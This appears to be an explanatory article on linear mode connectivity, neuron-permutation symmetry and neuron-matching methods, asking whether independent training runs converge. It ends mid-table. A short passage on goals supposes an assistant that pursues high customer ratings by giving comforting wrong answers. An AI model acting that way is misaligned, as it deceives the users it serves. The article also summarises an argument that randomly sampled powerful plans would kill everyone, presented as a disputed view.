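# Linear mode connectivity and permutation symmetry as evidence that independent training runs converge

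## Independent training runs and the random-program picture

Linear mode connectivity holds between two trained neural networks when every weighted average of their parameters gives a network that works about as well as the original two. Permutation symmetry means that a network computes exactly the same thing after neurons within a hidden layer swap places, along with their connections. Both are relevant to how similar two networks of the same kind will be if they are trained on the same data with different random choices. This similarity matters for predicting what a system will do before training it. It is also disputed in AI safety, because some writers picture training as a nearly random draw from all the programs that would fit the data.

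### How training works, and what varies between runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

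Training uses a score, called the loss, that measures how badly the network does. For a network that predicts numbers, the loss could be the average squared gap between the prediction and the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out which way a tiny change to each weight would reduce it, moving all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeating this many thousands of times. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the training examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

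A network's weights start at random values. The training examples arrive in random order, and engineers often alter them at random, for instance by flipping an image. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, treat the order and the alterations as noise that changes the path a network takes in training, even when the starting weights are the same. A single number, the seed, usually fixes all these random choices, so a run can in principle be repeated with the same seed. Two runs are independent when they have different starting weights and see the data in different orders.

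### The loss barrier

How far apart are two trained networks? The plain distance between their weights turns out to be a poor guide, for a reason the next example makes clear. A more useful test is to walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and watch the loss on the way. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two sets of weights and L for the loss. The loss barrier is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α between 0 and 1 of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

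The first term is the loss of the blended network. The other two give the loss expected if it changed linearly between the two original networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* and note that the peak usually comes at the midpoint, α = 0.5. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is about zero.

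The meaning of "about zero" depends on convention. Frankle and colleagues, who introduced the term, measured classification error at 30 evenly spaced points and treated a rise of under 2% as zero. They also subtracted the plain average of the two endpoint errors, and Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, does the same for loss. This makes no difference when the two networks are equally good. But if the endpoint losses are 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss rises evenly between them, the plain-average formula gives a barrier of 0.1 even though there is no bump, while the formula above gives zero.

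### Why identical networks can look far apart

The smallest useful example is a network with one input x and two ReLU units:

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x)

Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). At x = 3 its first unit outputs 3 and its second outputs 0. At x = −3 they output 0 and 3. So A computes |x|, the absolute value of x. If the training data are the points x = 1 and x = −1, each with correct answer 1, A's loss is zero.

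Network B is A with its two units swapped. Its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are still (1, 1). It also computes |x|, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Averaging the two networks' weights gives input weights (0, 0), so the midpoint outputs 0 for every x. Its squared error is 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, where A and B both have error 0. A blend with weight α on one network and 1 − α on the other outputs |2α − 1|·|x|, so the loss is 0.25 a quarter of the way along the path and reaches 1 at the midpoint, which makes the barrier 1. Swapping B's units back turns it into A and removes the barrier.

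In a network of any size, too, reordering the neurons in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing connections leaves the output unchanged for every input. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and, as Crisostomi explains, the counts for the separate layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total at about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier, compared with their upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

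Nothing in ordinary training prefers one of these orderings. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. The usual random initialization and gradient descent both treat all the neurons in a layer alike. If the neurons are shuffled at the start and the network is trained on the same batches, the result is the original final network with the same shuffle. Both starting networks are equally likely, so both final networks are too. Two independent runs that learned exactly the same thing would therefore almost always look like A and B, two copies of one function separated by a high loss barrier.

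This makes a raw barrier between independent runs weak evidence that they learned different things. It isn't evidence that they learned the same thing either. B is a copy of A by construction, while two real runs may differ in more than the order of their neurons, and the useful question is how much difference is left over once the best reordering is in place. (Finding that reordering in a large network is a hard computational problem in its own right.)

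### Training as a random draw

The random-program picture, as one could call it, opposes the idea that runs converge. It models a trained network as a program drawn at random, under some probability distribution, from all possible programs that fit the training data. On this view, the model is good enough that, apart from performance on the training data, one should expect of the network only what one would expect of the randomly drawn program.

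The best-known wording from the safety debate is about plans. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from "the space of all writable plans" (with the plans "weighted by length" in any existing formal language). All one knows about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as inventing a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that powerful involve gathering resources and removing threats. He then argues that current machine learning methods are heading for systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like randomly sampled plans than like plans a civilization of brilliant humans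 would produce. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation of such systems, and critics dispute the comparison.

Bensinger's draw is from plans that succeed at a task, while in the random-program picture of training the draw is from programs that fit data. Moving from the first to the second needs an argument. The phrase "weighted by length" also needs one, because the conclusion depends on the weighting and at least three versions of it are in use.

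The uniform version gives every function that fits the data the same probability. Suppose each input consists of four yes-or-no facts, giving 16 possible inputs, and the training data give the correct yes-or-no answer for 10 of them. The other 6 can be filled in 2⁶ = 64 ways. For any one unseen input, 32 of the 64 functions answer yes and 32 answer no. A learner that draws uniformly therefore does no better than chance on new inputs, and two such learners agree on a given new input half the time. Real networks do much better on new data, so the uniform version does not describe training. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review earlier work and report that standard designs and starting weights heavily favor simple functions.

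The length-weighted version gives shorter programs more probability. The usual rule halves a program's weight with each extra bit, so a 20-bit program is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as a 30-bit one. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in the 1960s. This version is the closest to Bensinger's words. But gradient descent never measures program length, so anyone who uses this version to explain neural networks has to explain why training would behave as if it did.

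The volume-weighted version repeatedly samples weights from the distribution that sets a network's starting weights and keeps only the samples that fit the data. A function's probability is the share of kept samples that compute it. The central object is the parameter-function map from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which takes each setting of the weights to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

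The two-unit network's function, for example, has one slope for positive x and one for negative x, and in principle they can be any two numbers. If the input weights are drawn at random, with plus and minus equally likely, both have the same sign half the time. Both units then respond on the same side of zero, and the function is flat on the other side, with an output of exactly 0. Drawing the two slopes evenly from some range would almost never produce such a function. Drawing weights at random therefore differs greatly from drawing functions at random, and people who say "a random network that fits the data" often leave it unclear which they mean.

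Researchers can test whether SGD resembles the volume-weighted draw. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares two probabilities for a function f and a training set S: the probability that SGD ends at f, and the probability that randomly drawn weights express f given that they fit S. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong claim from a more modest one. The strong claim is that the chance of ending at weights θ is proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the starting distribution. They think this is probably false for real networks. They endorse the modest claim, that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's size under ρ, even if the rule fails within the region. Nobody could carry out the draw in practice, since they estimate that, for a small language model with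 31 million weights, the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

A related claim, the volume hypothesis, is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up much more volume than those that do badly (*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, 2025). Pakman and colleagues object that doing well on new data depends on which new data one picks, and they prefer to treat the hypothesis as a consequence of the bias toward simple functions.

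Agreement between independent runs is evidence about how concentrated the distribution of trained functions is. It cannot refute the bare statement that training is a random draw, because any training method with a random seed draws from some distribution. If function f has probability P(f), two independent runs end at the same function with probability equal to the sum of P(f)² over all f. With 64 equally likely functions, that is 1/64, or under 2%. If one function has 90% of the probability, it is at least 81%. Frequent agreement would therefore be strong evidence against the uniform version. It might not be evidence against the length-weighted and volume-weighted versions, since both can put most of their probability on a few functions.

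### Five levels of convergence

"The same function" is also too crude a target for large networks, which never match exactly. Two runs can converge at any of five levels:

1. Weights up to reordering: once the neurons are matched, the weights nearly coincide, or at least no loss barrier separates them.
2. Representations: the layers produce similar patterns of activation in response to the same inputs, and contain the same features.
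3. Mechanism: the networks get their answers by the same internal computation.
4. Behavior on unfamiliar inputs: the networks give the same answers on inputs unlike the training data.
5. Goals: if the systems pursue outcomes at all, they pursue the same ones.

If two runs had exactly the same weights up to reordering, the other four would follow. Experiments almost never find that. They find low barriers, which guarantee much less. For example, two copies of the two-unit network could be trained only on the point x = 1, with correct answer 1. Both have input weights (1, −1), but the output weights are (1, 0) in one copy and (1, 1) in the other. Both copies and every blend of them output 1 at x = 1, so the barrier is exactly zero. Their hidden representations are also identical, because their input weights are the same. Yet at x = −1 one copy outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. More training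 on x = 1 would never remove this difference, because the second unit outputs 0 there and gradient descent leaves its weights at their initial values. Bürgin and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which the inputs that reach a layer tend to fill only a small part of the available space, and changes to the weights can leave the function nearly the same there while altering it greatly elsewhere.

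Two networks can share features without sharing a mechanism. For example, two image classifiers might both have a feature for woolly texture and a feature for the outline of a sheep, but one bases its answer "sheep" on the wool and the other on the outline. They agree on ordinary photographs of sheep but may disagree on a freshly shorn one. Even two classifiers that both add up wool and outline can disagree on the shorn sheep if they weight the two features differently, so sharing a broad mechanism doesn't guarantee the same behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

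Likewise, a difference at one level doesn't imply a difference at another. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that other changes besides reordering also preserve a network's function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the function the same, but no reordering can make the weights match again. Two sorting programs can also use quite different methods and return the same list every time.

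Goals are the hardest level to check because we can tell them apart only when they would lead to different actions. An automated assistant that aims to solve customers' problems and one that aims for high customer ratings will act the same way in most conversations, including many unusual ones. They will act differently when a customer would be happier with a comforting wrong answer, and a test without such cases would not distinguish them.

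## Paths of low loss between trained networks

In 2018, two teams found that separately trained networks can be joined by curved paths along which the error stays low. Researchers had usually pictured each trained network at the bottom of its own valley, with high ground between valleys. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained VGG-16, an image classifier, twice from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network got about 7% of new photographs wrong. Halfway along the straight line between them the error was 90%, the rate for random guessing, which fitted the picture of separate valleys. But the team also found a curved path between the two networks on which the error never went above 7.01%. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers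 in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a different method.

### Fitting a curve between two networks

Garipov and colleagues bend the path with a third set of weights, θ:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

At t = 0 this gives the first network, w₁, and at t = 1 the second, w₂. The fitting procedure picks a random t, builds the network φ(t), measures its loss on a batch of training examples and moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers that loss. It repeats these steps many times, keeping w₁ and w₂ fixed. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the error of the 164-layer network ResNet-164 was 24.4% at the ends and at most 26.1% on the curve, but reached 98.8% on the straight line.

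Draxler and colleagues instead connect the two trained networks with a chain of intermediate networks. Their procedure lowers the loss of each intermediate network while keeping the networks spaced out along the chain, and it adds more wherever the loss between neighbors is too high. For their deep networks, the error on new images rose along the path by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that low-loss networks form one connected region.

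A flat curve is only weak evidence that the two ends agree, though, because θ has as many parameters as the network and the procedure trains it on the same data as the ends. The middle of the curve is in effect another trained network. The route is also not unique. When Garipov and colleagues twice fitted a path with a single bend between the same two VGG-16 networks, the two bends were 29.6 apart, compared with 50 for the ends.

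Draxler and colleagues suggest that flat paths exist because networks have neurons to spare. The two-unit network for |x| shows how this works. Give it a third unit that is idle, with input and output weights of 0. Network A now has input weights (1, −1, 0), its swapped copy B has (−1, 1, 0), and both have output weights (1, 1, 0). One can walk from A to B at zero loss:

1. Raise the third unit's input weight to 1. Its output weight is 0, so the function stays the same.
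2. Shift the first unit's output weight to the third unit, keeping the total at 1. Both units compute ReLU(x), so again nothing changes.
3. The first unit is now idle. Change its input weight from 1 to −1, then shift the second unit's output weight to it.
4. The second unit is now idle. Change its input weight from −1 to 1, shift the third unit's output weight to it, and return the third unit's input weight to 0.

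Without the third unit, no such path exists, curved or straight. The first unit's input weight must pass through 0 on its way from 1 to −1, and at that point the other unit can respond to x = 1 or x = −1 but not both.

If a layer has enough units to hold two networks, the same construction connects networks that compute different functions. Suppose f and g both fit the training data exactly. The path starts at f, with half of the units idle. It first changes the idle units' input weights to g's, then scales f's output weights down to zero while scaling g's up from zero. As s goes from 0 to 1 in this second step, the output is (1 − s)·f(x) + s·g(x), which is correct on every training example because f and g are, even if they disagree on every other input.

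Trained networks joined by a curve of low loss still make different predictions. In experiments by Garipov and colleagues, two independently trained ResNet-164 networks gave different answers on 19.97% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of images two connected networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Lubana and colleagues built networks to use different mechanisms and found that curved paths of low loss joined them but straight ones did not.

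(Some writers use "basin" more loosely than this. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a high barrier on the straight line and a flat curve between two networks that solve physics equations, and concludes that they share a basin. Under the straight-line definition they don't.)

Two networks can be connected by a low-loss path that ordinary training is very unlikely to cross. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, placed image classifiers partway along flat paths and ran SGD while repeatedly pulling them back onto the path. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even over a stretch where the loss was slightly higher at the end. This happens because the path runs along the floor of a valley in the loss, and the floor is level but the walls get steeper toward the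 middle. Noise from small batches keeps pushing the network up the walls, and part of the force pushing it back down points along the valley toward the flatter end. In a simple model with wall steepness g(y) at position y and noise of strength T, the average pull along the valley is proportional to T·g′(y)/g(y), so it disappears without noise. Smaller batches and larger training steps, which both add noise, did speed up the drift.

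### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues studied training itself instead of fitting a curve. They trained one network for t steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the barrier on the straight line between the finished copies, and repeated this for many values of t. The procedure doesn't search for a low-loss path, so a flat line is much less likely to occur by accident.

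At t = 0 the copies share their starting weights and nothing else. Even so, the error halfway between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than one percentage point. So the starting weights alone do not decide where a run ends up. For larger t the barrier shrank, and it fell below the 2% threshold surprisingly early:

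| Network | Images | Copies stop separating at | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

Copies made later have less training left in which to drift apart, which could by itself explain their lower barriers. Frankle and colleagues checked this for the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving the copies a full-length training run at every value of t, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. A more serious limitation is that the figures in the table use error on new images. When error was measured on the training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any t they tried.

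In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that copies split from a common network ended up linearly connected, while control networks trained with the same procedure, split time and data order, but not split from a common network, did not. The connection therefore comes from the shared early training. Yunis also found that the split point often comes before the loss has halved, so the region where the network will finish is often settled while it is still bad at its task.

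That region spans many dimensions. When Yunis trained many copies from one split, the finished networks spread out in as many dimensions as their number allowed, and loss was low throughout the space between them. The copies can therefore still end training at different points, though this freedom keeps shrinking as training continues. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the spawning experiment and found that a hump in steepness remains between the finished copies even when the split is late enough that the hump in loss has gone.

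### A single changed weight

Different data orders disturb a network at every step, so the spawning experiment doesn't show whether copies separate because of these repeated disturbances or because early training amplifies any small difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two effects. They trained pairs of networks with the same starting weights, data order and image alterations, using hardware settings that made the computation exactly repeatable. Undisturbed pairs finished identical. They then disturbed one network in a pair once, at a chosen moment, and let both finish training.

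For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation at the start of training only 0.01% the size of the initial weights produced a large loss barrier. A tiny change to a single weight was also enough, even though it was well below the noise that ordinary hardware introduces through small differences in arithmetic. Using the same seed twice therefore does not guarantee the same basin unless the hardware is also deterministic.

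The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when they came only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a very large disturbance, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose training steps grew to full size more slowly, but even combining these changes did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at the start. The name "butterfly effect" fits only loosely, because small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system, whereas Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the twins nor the barrier did.

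Reordering the neurons to match the twins tests whether the barrier comes only from a difference in neuron order, in which case it would mean little. The reordering did not lower the barriers at all, and larger barriers went with larger differences in the networks' representations. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the twins differ in function, though they concede that a better matching method might still lower the barriers. Their reading is plausible because the twins start with their neurons in the same order, which should make matching easier than for independent runs.

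Networks that have already trained on one task are far more stable when they train on another. A ResNet-50 that finished training on CIFAR-100 before training on CIFAR-10 showed barriers of 0.00 for disturbances of up to 1% of the starting scale. Language models were less predictable. Among versions of BERT, an early Google language model, the one with the most prior training had the largest barriers on two of five follow-up tasks. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to its original data but did not test this.

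### Networks from different optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Laboratories use different optimizers, so it matters whether the choice leads networks to separate regions of weight space. Gotmare and colleagues fitted low-loss curves between image classifiers trained with different optimizers, according to Garipov and colleagues. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, studied language models trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and the newer Muon, which treats each layer's weight matrix as a whole and evens out the step across directions.

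One study trained GPT-2 models of about 30 and 50 million weights from independent starts. Its method matches the neurons and removes other differences that don't affect the function, so it goes further than the experiments above. Even then, across five text collections, the straight lines had loss barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 between two AdamW models and 0.18 to 0.43 between two Muon models. A barrier of 0.4 means the blended model gives the correct next piece of text about a third less probability than the original models do, on a geometric average. Adding one fitted bend to the path cut the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

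A path with one bend also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model. The losses at the ends were 3.51 and 3.48, and the loss in between reached about 3.55. By one measure, the number of directions on which a weight matrix acts strongly rose steadily along the path, from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. So the two optimizers produced clearly different weights, yet a flat path still connected them. The earlier objection to fitted paths applies fully here.

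Zhang and colleagues also prove that such paths need not exist in small networks. Their example has two ReLU units and inputs in opposite pairs, x and −x, like the training data for |x|. Each unit can respond to only one member of a pair, so the two units must respond to different members. Any path that changes which unit responds to which input passes through a point where neither unit responds to some input, and the loss rises there. According to earlier theory, AdamW leads to solutions that limit the largest single weight, while Muon leads to solutions that limit how far a weight matrix can stretch any input. For suitable data, these limits lead to different assignments of inputs to units, and every path between the two kinds of solution then reaches a loss of at least ½. This separation disappears in wide enough networks, where all the zero-loss solutions are connected.

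Sharing a starting point seems to matter more than sharing an optimizer. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two ways of continuing to train the same language model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, while evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move toward the ones that score well. There was no significant barrier on the straight line between the two resulting models, even without reordering neurons or fitting a curved path.

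### When the outcome is settled

In image classifiers, the starting weights and the random choices made in the first few percent of training, or the first fifth for the larger networks, determine which basin a network ends up in. After that, ordinary noise in the data order no longer changes the basin, but a large enough disturbance still can, even much later. The content of the data also matters early in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2019 finding by Achille and colleagues that degrading the data causes permanent deficits only if it happens early in training.

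This complicates the random-program picture without refuting it. If training selects a program at random, much of the selection happens before the network has learned to do its task well, and the rest of training develops whatever the early steps selected. A volume-weighted draw could still predict how often each final function appears, because that prediction doesn't depend on when the selection happens. But the results don't support the idea that every program that fits the data remains a possible outcome of a run until the end of training.

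They also limit what counts as an independent run. Many language models in use are further-trained versions of a shared base model, and these versions tend to stay close together. *Are we Merging the Right Models* (2026) measures barriers between versions trained with LoRA, a method that restricts each change to a few directions in a weight matrix. The barriers grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted versions. Other further-trained language models do end up in different basins. Still, when versions of one base model agree, much of the agreement may come from their shared training, so it is poor evidence that runs from separate starts would also agree.

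## Matching the neurons of two networks

Networks trained from separate random weights almost always have a high loss barrier between them, and part of that barrier comes only from the order of their neurons. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) conjectured that neuron order accounts for nearly all of the barrier. If so, independent runs mostly end in permuted copies of a single basin, and putting the neurons in the right order should remove nearly all of the barrier.

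### The permutation conjecture

According to the conjecture, if a network is wide enough, meaning it has enough neurons per layer, SGD very probably ends in a set of solutions whose neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two solutions. The restriction to solutions that SGD reaches matters, because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed other solutions that no reordering connects.

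A direct test would try every ordering of the neurons, but this is feasible only for tiny networks because a single layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10¹³ orderings. Entezari and colleagues therefore compared two groups of networks. One group came from independent runs, and the other contained copies of a single trained network with the neurons randomly shuffled, so the conjecture was true of it by construction. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two groups were very similar and changed in the same way with width, depth and dataset. They grew with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, and then shrank. Adding layers raised the barriers sharply.

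This is what the conjecture predicts, but in deep networks it would also happen if the independent runs had nothing in common. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, blending two runs raised the training error by about 90 percentage points, to the level of random guessing. The barrier can't go any higher, so it would be the same for shuffled copies and unrelated networks. The results for shallow networks are better evidence because many of their barriers were well below this maximum.

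The team also searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. For shallow networks on easy datasets, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, it sometimes removed the barrier entirely, and it did about equally well on the independent runs and the shuffled copies. For deep image classifiers it failed on both. But a perfect ordering of the shuffled copies existed and the search missed it, so its failure on the independent runs isn't evidence against the conjecture.

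### Three ways to match neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced random search with methods that solve for the ordering. The oldest, activation matching, dates to a 2015 paper by Li and colleagues. It runs both networks on the same inputs and records each neuron's outputs as a list with one number per input. It then pairs the neurons of A with those of B to minimize the sum of squared differences between the paired lists. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the numbers in their lists, so this is the same as maximizing the sum of the products of the paired numbers.

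Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of three neurons. On three inputs, A's neurons output (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and B's output (3, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The score for a pair of neurons, one from each network, is the product of their outputs on each input, added up over the three inputs. The first neurons, A1 and B1, score 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 8.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
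|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| A2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

A matching takes one score from each row and each column. There are 3! = 6 ways to do this, with totals of 16, 10, 18, 7, 8 and 3. The best matching totals 18 and pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. Taking the highest single score first would pair A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total of 16. The sum of squared differences is 5 for the best matching and 9 for this greedy one.

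Finding the best activation matching for a layer is a linear assignment problem. A layer of 512 neurons has too many possible matchings to check one by one, but exact algorithms such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one quickly. Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering the neurons in one layer doesn't change the outputs recorded in another.

Weight matching reorders one network's neurons to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's, without using any data. The score for a pair of neurons is the sum of the products of their incoming weights plus the same sum for their outgoing weights. In the two-unit network for |x| from earlier, A has input weights (1, −1), its swapped copy B has (−1, 1), and both have output weights (1, 1). Pairing A's first unit with B's first scores 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0, while pairing it with B's second scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. A's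 second unit likewise scores 0 with B's second and 2 with B's first. Weight matching therefore chooses the swap, which has a total score of 4 instead of 0 and removes the barrier.

Deeper networks are harder, because a neuron's incoming weights come from neurons whose order is also undecided. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orderings for all layers together is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can even guarantee to come within a fixed factor of the best total (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP). They settle for improving one layer at a time:

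1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Take the hidden layers in random order. For each one, hold the order of all the other layers fixed, so that the scores are plain numbers.
3. Solve the assignment problem for that layer and reorder its neurons.
4. Go through all the layers again until nothing changes.

No step lowers the total similarity, so the procedure eventually stops. It may stop at an ordering that can't be improved by changing any single layer, even though a better ordering exists. The procedure usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

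The last method, learned matching, directly tries to minimize the loss halfway between A and the reordered B. An ordering is a discrete choice, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. Instead, the method keeps an extra set of weights that it can change freely. At each step it finds the ordering of B closest to these free weights, measures the loss at the midpoint using that ordering, and applies the resulting gradient to the free weights. It gave the lowest barriers of the three methods but takes far more computing time.

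### Zero barriers in wide networks

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to reach a zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets, but they had to make the networks much wider. At the normal width of ResNet-20, a clear barrier remained. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%.

In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at several widths and matched them in 50 pairs. After matching, the barriers stayed large at one and two times the standard width and reached zero only at 16 to 32 times. One intuitive reason is that a neuron in a wider layer has more possible partners. Networks of ordinary width may have a good ordering that the methods miss, or they may differ in ways that no reordering can remove. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that reordering is only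 part of the explanation.

Fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, seem to match more easily than convolutional networks, in which neurons scan an image for small patterns. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) applied activation matching to both in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*. In fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the barrier disappeared once the layers were wide enough. In convolutional networks, a barrier remained in most settings, even at large widths. The barrier also grew when training took larger steps, close to the point where training becomes unstable. Benzing and colleagues conclude that SGD with large steps finds solutions that really differ.

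There is also some evidence that matched networks hold useful information for each other. Kiss and colleagues took a ResNet-20 with 16 times the normal width and moved it a tenth of the way toward its matched partner. This raised its accuracy on new images by a small but consistent amount, 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it toward a partner with the neurons still in their original order lowered accuracy slightly, and moving it toward a random point as far away as the partner made no difference.

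### Variance collapse

Some of the barrier that remains after matching arises because neurons' signals vary too little in the blended networks. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that the signals varied less across inputs with each successive layer. In the last layers of a 35-layer blended network, they were nearly constant, so the network could hardly tell one input from another.

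To see why, take a neuron in the first layer of A with signal X₁ and its matched partner in B with signal X₂. Both signals are taken before the ReLU. At the midpoint, the blended neuron has the signal (X₁ + X₂)/2. If both signals have variance s² and their correlation is r, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

Blending two matched neurons preserves their variance if they are perfectly correlated and halves it if they are uncorrelated. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so the blended neuron keeps 70% of the variance. This relationship holds exactly only in the first layer, but the lost variance builds up with depth. If each of ten layers kept 70% of the variance that reached it, less than 3% would remain at the end.

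The repair is to rescale and shift each neuron in the blended network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of those in the two original networks. In the first layer, with r = 0.4, this multiplies the signal by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. The correction needs only about 5,000 training examples. It made a great difference to standard ResNets, as the accuracy of the midpoint network shows:

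| Network and images | Original networks | Midpoint, matched | Midpoint, matched and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 77% | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | about 77% | under 1% | 64.2% |

This also explains a conflict between earlier results. Singh and Jaggi used a more flexible matching method on ResNets and still found a barrier of 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while Ainsworth and colleagues found none. Standard ResNets use batch normalization, which multiplies each signal by a fixed number after training and so passes the shrinkage on. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced it with layer normalization, which recomputes the scale for every input and can undo some of the shrinkage. When Jordan and colleagues tested ResNet-20 at eight times normal width, the midpoint between the matched networks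 had 90.3% accuracy with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. After the repair, both were above 93%.

As Jordan and colleagues concede, the rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals, so these results support only a looser form of the conjecture. Benzing and colleagues did not apply such a correction, so some of the barriers in their convolutional networks may come from variance collapse. It is less clear that variance collapse could explain the effect of larger training steps.

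The correlation of 0.4 means that a neuron's best match in the other network linearly explains only about 16% of its variance (0.4² = 0.16). Even a network that blends well with another is therefore far from a reordered copy of it.

### Matching transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough to match two transformers, the type of network used in large language models. All layers of a transformer read from and write to one shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of ordinary neurons.

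Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, match transformers using a larger set of changes that leave the function intact. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. The residual stream can also be rotated, if every layer that writes to it rotates its output and every layer that reads from it reverses the rotation. Each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, but this can be written as dividing the stream by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Rotating the input to a layer of ReLU neurons would not work, because ReLU treats each number separately.

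The best rotation for matching the weights along the stream has an exact formula, so weight matching needs only a small extension. Learned matching starts from the weight-matching result and builds a blend of the two networks, with a random share of between 40% and 60% from each. It then adjusts the rotation and the orderings to lower the blend's loss on training data. The barriers on new data were as follows:

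| Method | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
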